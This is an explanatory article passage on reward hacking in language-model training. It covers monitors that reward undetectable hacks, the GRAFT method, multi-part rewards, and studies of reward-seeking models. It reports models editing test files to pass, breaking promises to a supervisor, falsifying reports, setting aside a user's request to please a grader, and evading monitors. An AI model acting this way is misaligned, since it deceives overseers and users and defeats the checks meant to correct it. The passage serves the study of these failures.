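Another approach is to have a monitor read each attempt and to withhold the reward when it detects a hack. The difficulty is that the monitor then becomes part of the success check. Suppose honest attempts pass 60 per cent of the time and two different hacks always pass the tests. The monitor catches the first hack 95 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time. With no reward for detected hacks, the average rewards are:

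| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.60 |
| First hack | 0.05 |
| Second hack | 0.90 |

Training would favour the second hack. Eventually every attempt could be a hack while the monitor flagged only one in ten, so a trainer who relied on the monitor would think the problem was nearly solved.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor detects a hack. The model still learns from the hack, but GRAFT confines the changes to a designated set of parameters, which are deleted after training. In the experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended tasks. This may be because the hacks share something that the model can learn in one set of parameters, so deleting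 those parameters also removes the undetected hacks. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, and a large model might learn hacks that have less in common.

### A rising reward and falling accuracy

A trainer who watches only the reward may not notice a problem. Verma's book on training language models with one or a few graphics processors mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

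This can happen without any tampering when a reward has several parts. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching, using a reward with five components. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and up to 1 more for other qualities, such as tidy formatting and sensible use of the search tool. The model's answers get worse while their other qualities improve:

| | Before | After |
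|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 20% |
| Average points for other qualities | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average reward if the parts are added | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Average reward if other qualities count only in correct answers | 0.42 | 0.38 |

When the parts are added, the reward rises by more than half even though the model is right less often. Verma recommends *gating* the reward on correctness once a model starts to exploit a reward with several objectives. With the strict gate in the last row, the reward falls along with accuracy. The figures assume that correct and incorrect answers earn the same average for their other qualities. A gate doesn't remove the conflict completely, because the gated reward would have risen to about 0.48 if accuracy had fallen only to 25 per cent.

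A success-or-failure signal with an exact check avoids this problem, and a gap can appear only if the model does worse on problems outside the training set. However, the trainer can no longer reward tidy formatting, which might have been useful.

The trainer needs a separate test large enough to give reliable results. Verma found that results ranked differently on 500 samples than on 36. At an accuracy of 25 per cent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500. The smaller test would probably not clearly show a 5-point drop in accuracy during training.

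### Learning what the grader wants

The boat's policy presumably contained nothing about who awarded the points. But a language model is trained on text about graders and tests, and it may learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when it learns something new about the grader's preferences.

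Some models write down their reasoning about what the grader rewards. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set the user's request aside. Written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, though, because a model can act on information about the grader without mentioning it. Success during training doesn't help identify reward-seeking either, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

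Højmark and colleagues therefore created disagreements by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate.

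The documents had to give the two authorities conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the documents stated only one authority's preference, and models often inferred that the others wanted the same.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task. It broke the promise at these rates:

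| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9 per cent rate is less reassuring than it looks, because that copy kept its promise when the grader favoured honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. In a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

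Højmark and colleagues also tested choices of coding style in which neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks, because honesty could be a special case. The average tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding tests grew over four stages of training, though the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The change was much smaller when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

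Models that had learned to tamper with tests were even more sensitive. The safety organisation Redwood Research had trained two openly available models on coding tasks until they passed by modifying the test files. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the tricks these models had learned, so they had apparently learned something broader than how to edit test files.

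These results don't show that every success signal, optimised for long enough, produces a reward-seeker. The o3 results come from one run, and mostly from short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project for a training course, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce them by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but a weak setup could also explain the result. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

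The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is very rare at the start. A small calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a habit that helps in only one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common in that task as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each update multiplies the weight of a strategy that helped by 1.1. The general strategy helps in every kind of task, so its weight grows with every update, while the habit's weight grows only with updates on its own kind of task.

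With 100 updates on that one kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the habit stays 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. If the trainer divides the same 100 updates between two kinds of task, the habit ends up only about 8 times as common. With ten kinds, the general strategy becomes about five times as common as the habit. The calculation assumes that reading the grader works equally well in every task, and it leaves out doing what the developer intended, which is also a strategy that can work everywhere.

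Researchers are beginning to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on different training methods and models. If the framework holds up, developers could use it to look for the source of an unwanted trait in the training before deciding whether to change the reward, the tasks or the starting model.

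Replacing the reward with demonstrations wouldn't necessarily prevent reward-seeking. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please graders, using only supervised fine-tuning on examples of that behaviour. When they set the grader's preference against the users' on a style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by 81 percentage points. The version that had learned to tamper with tests through reinforcement learning shifted by 83 points, and the original model by 29.
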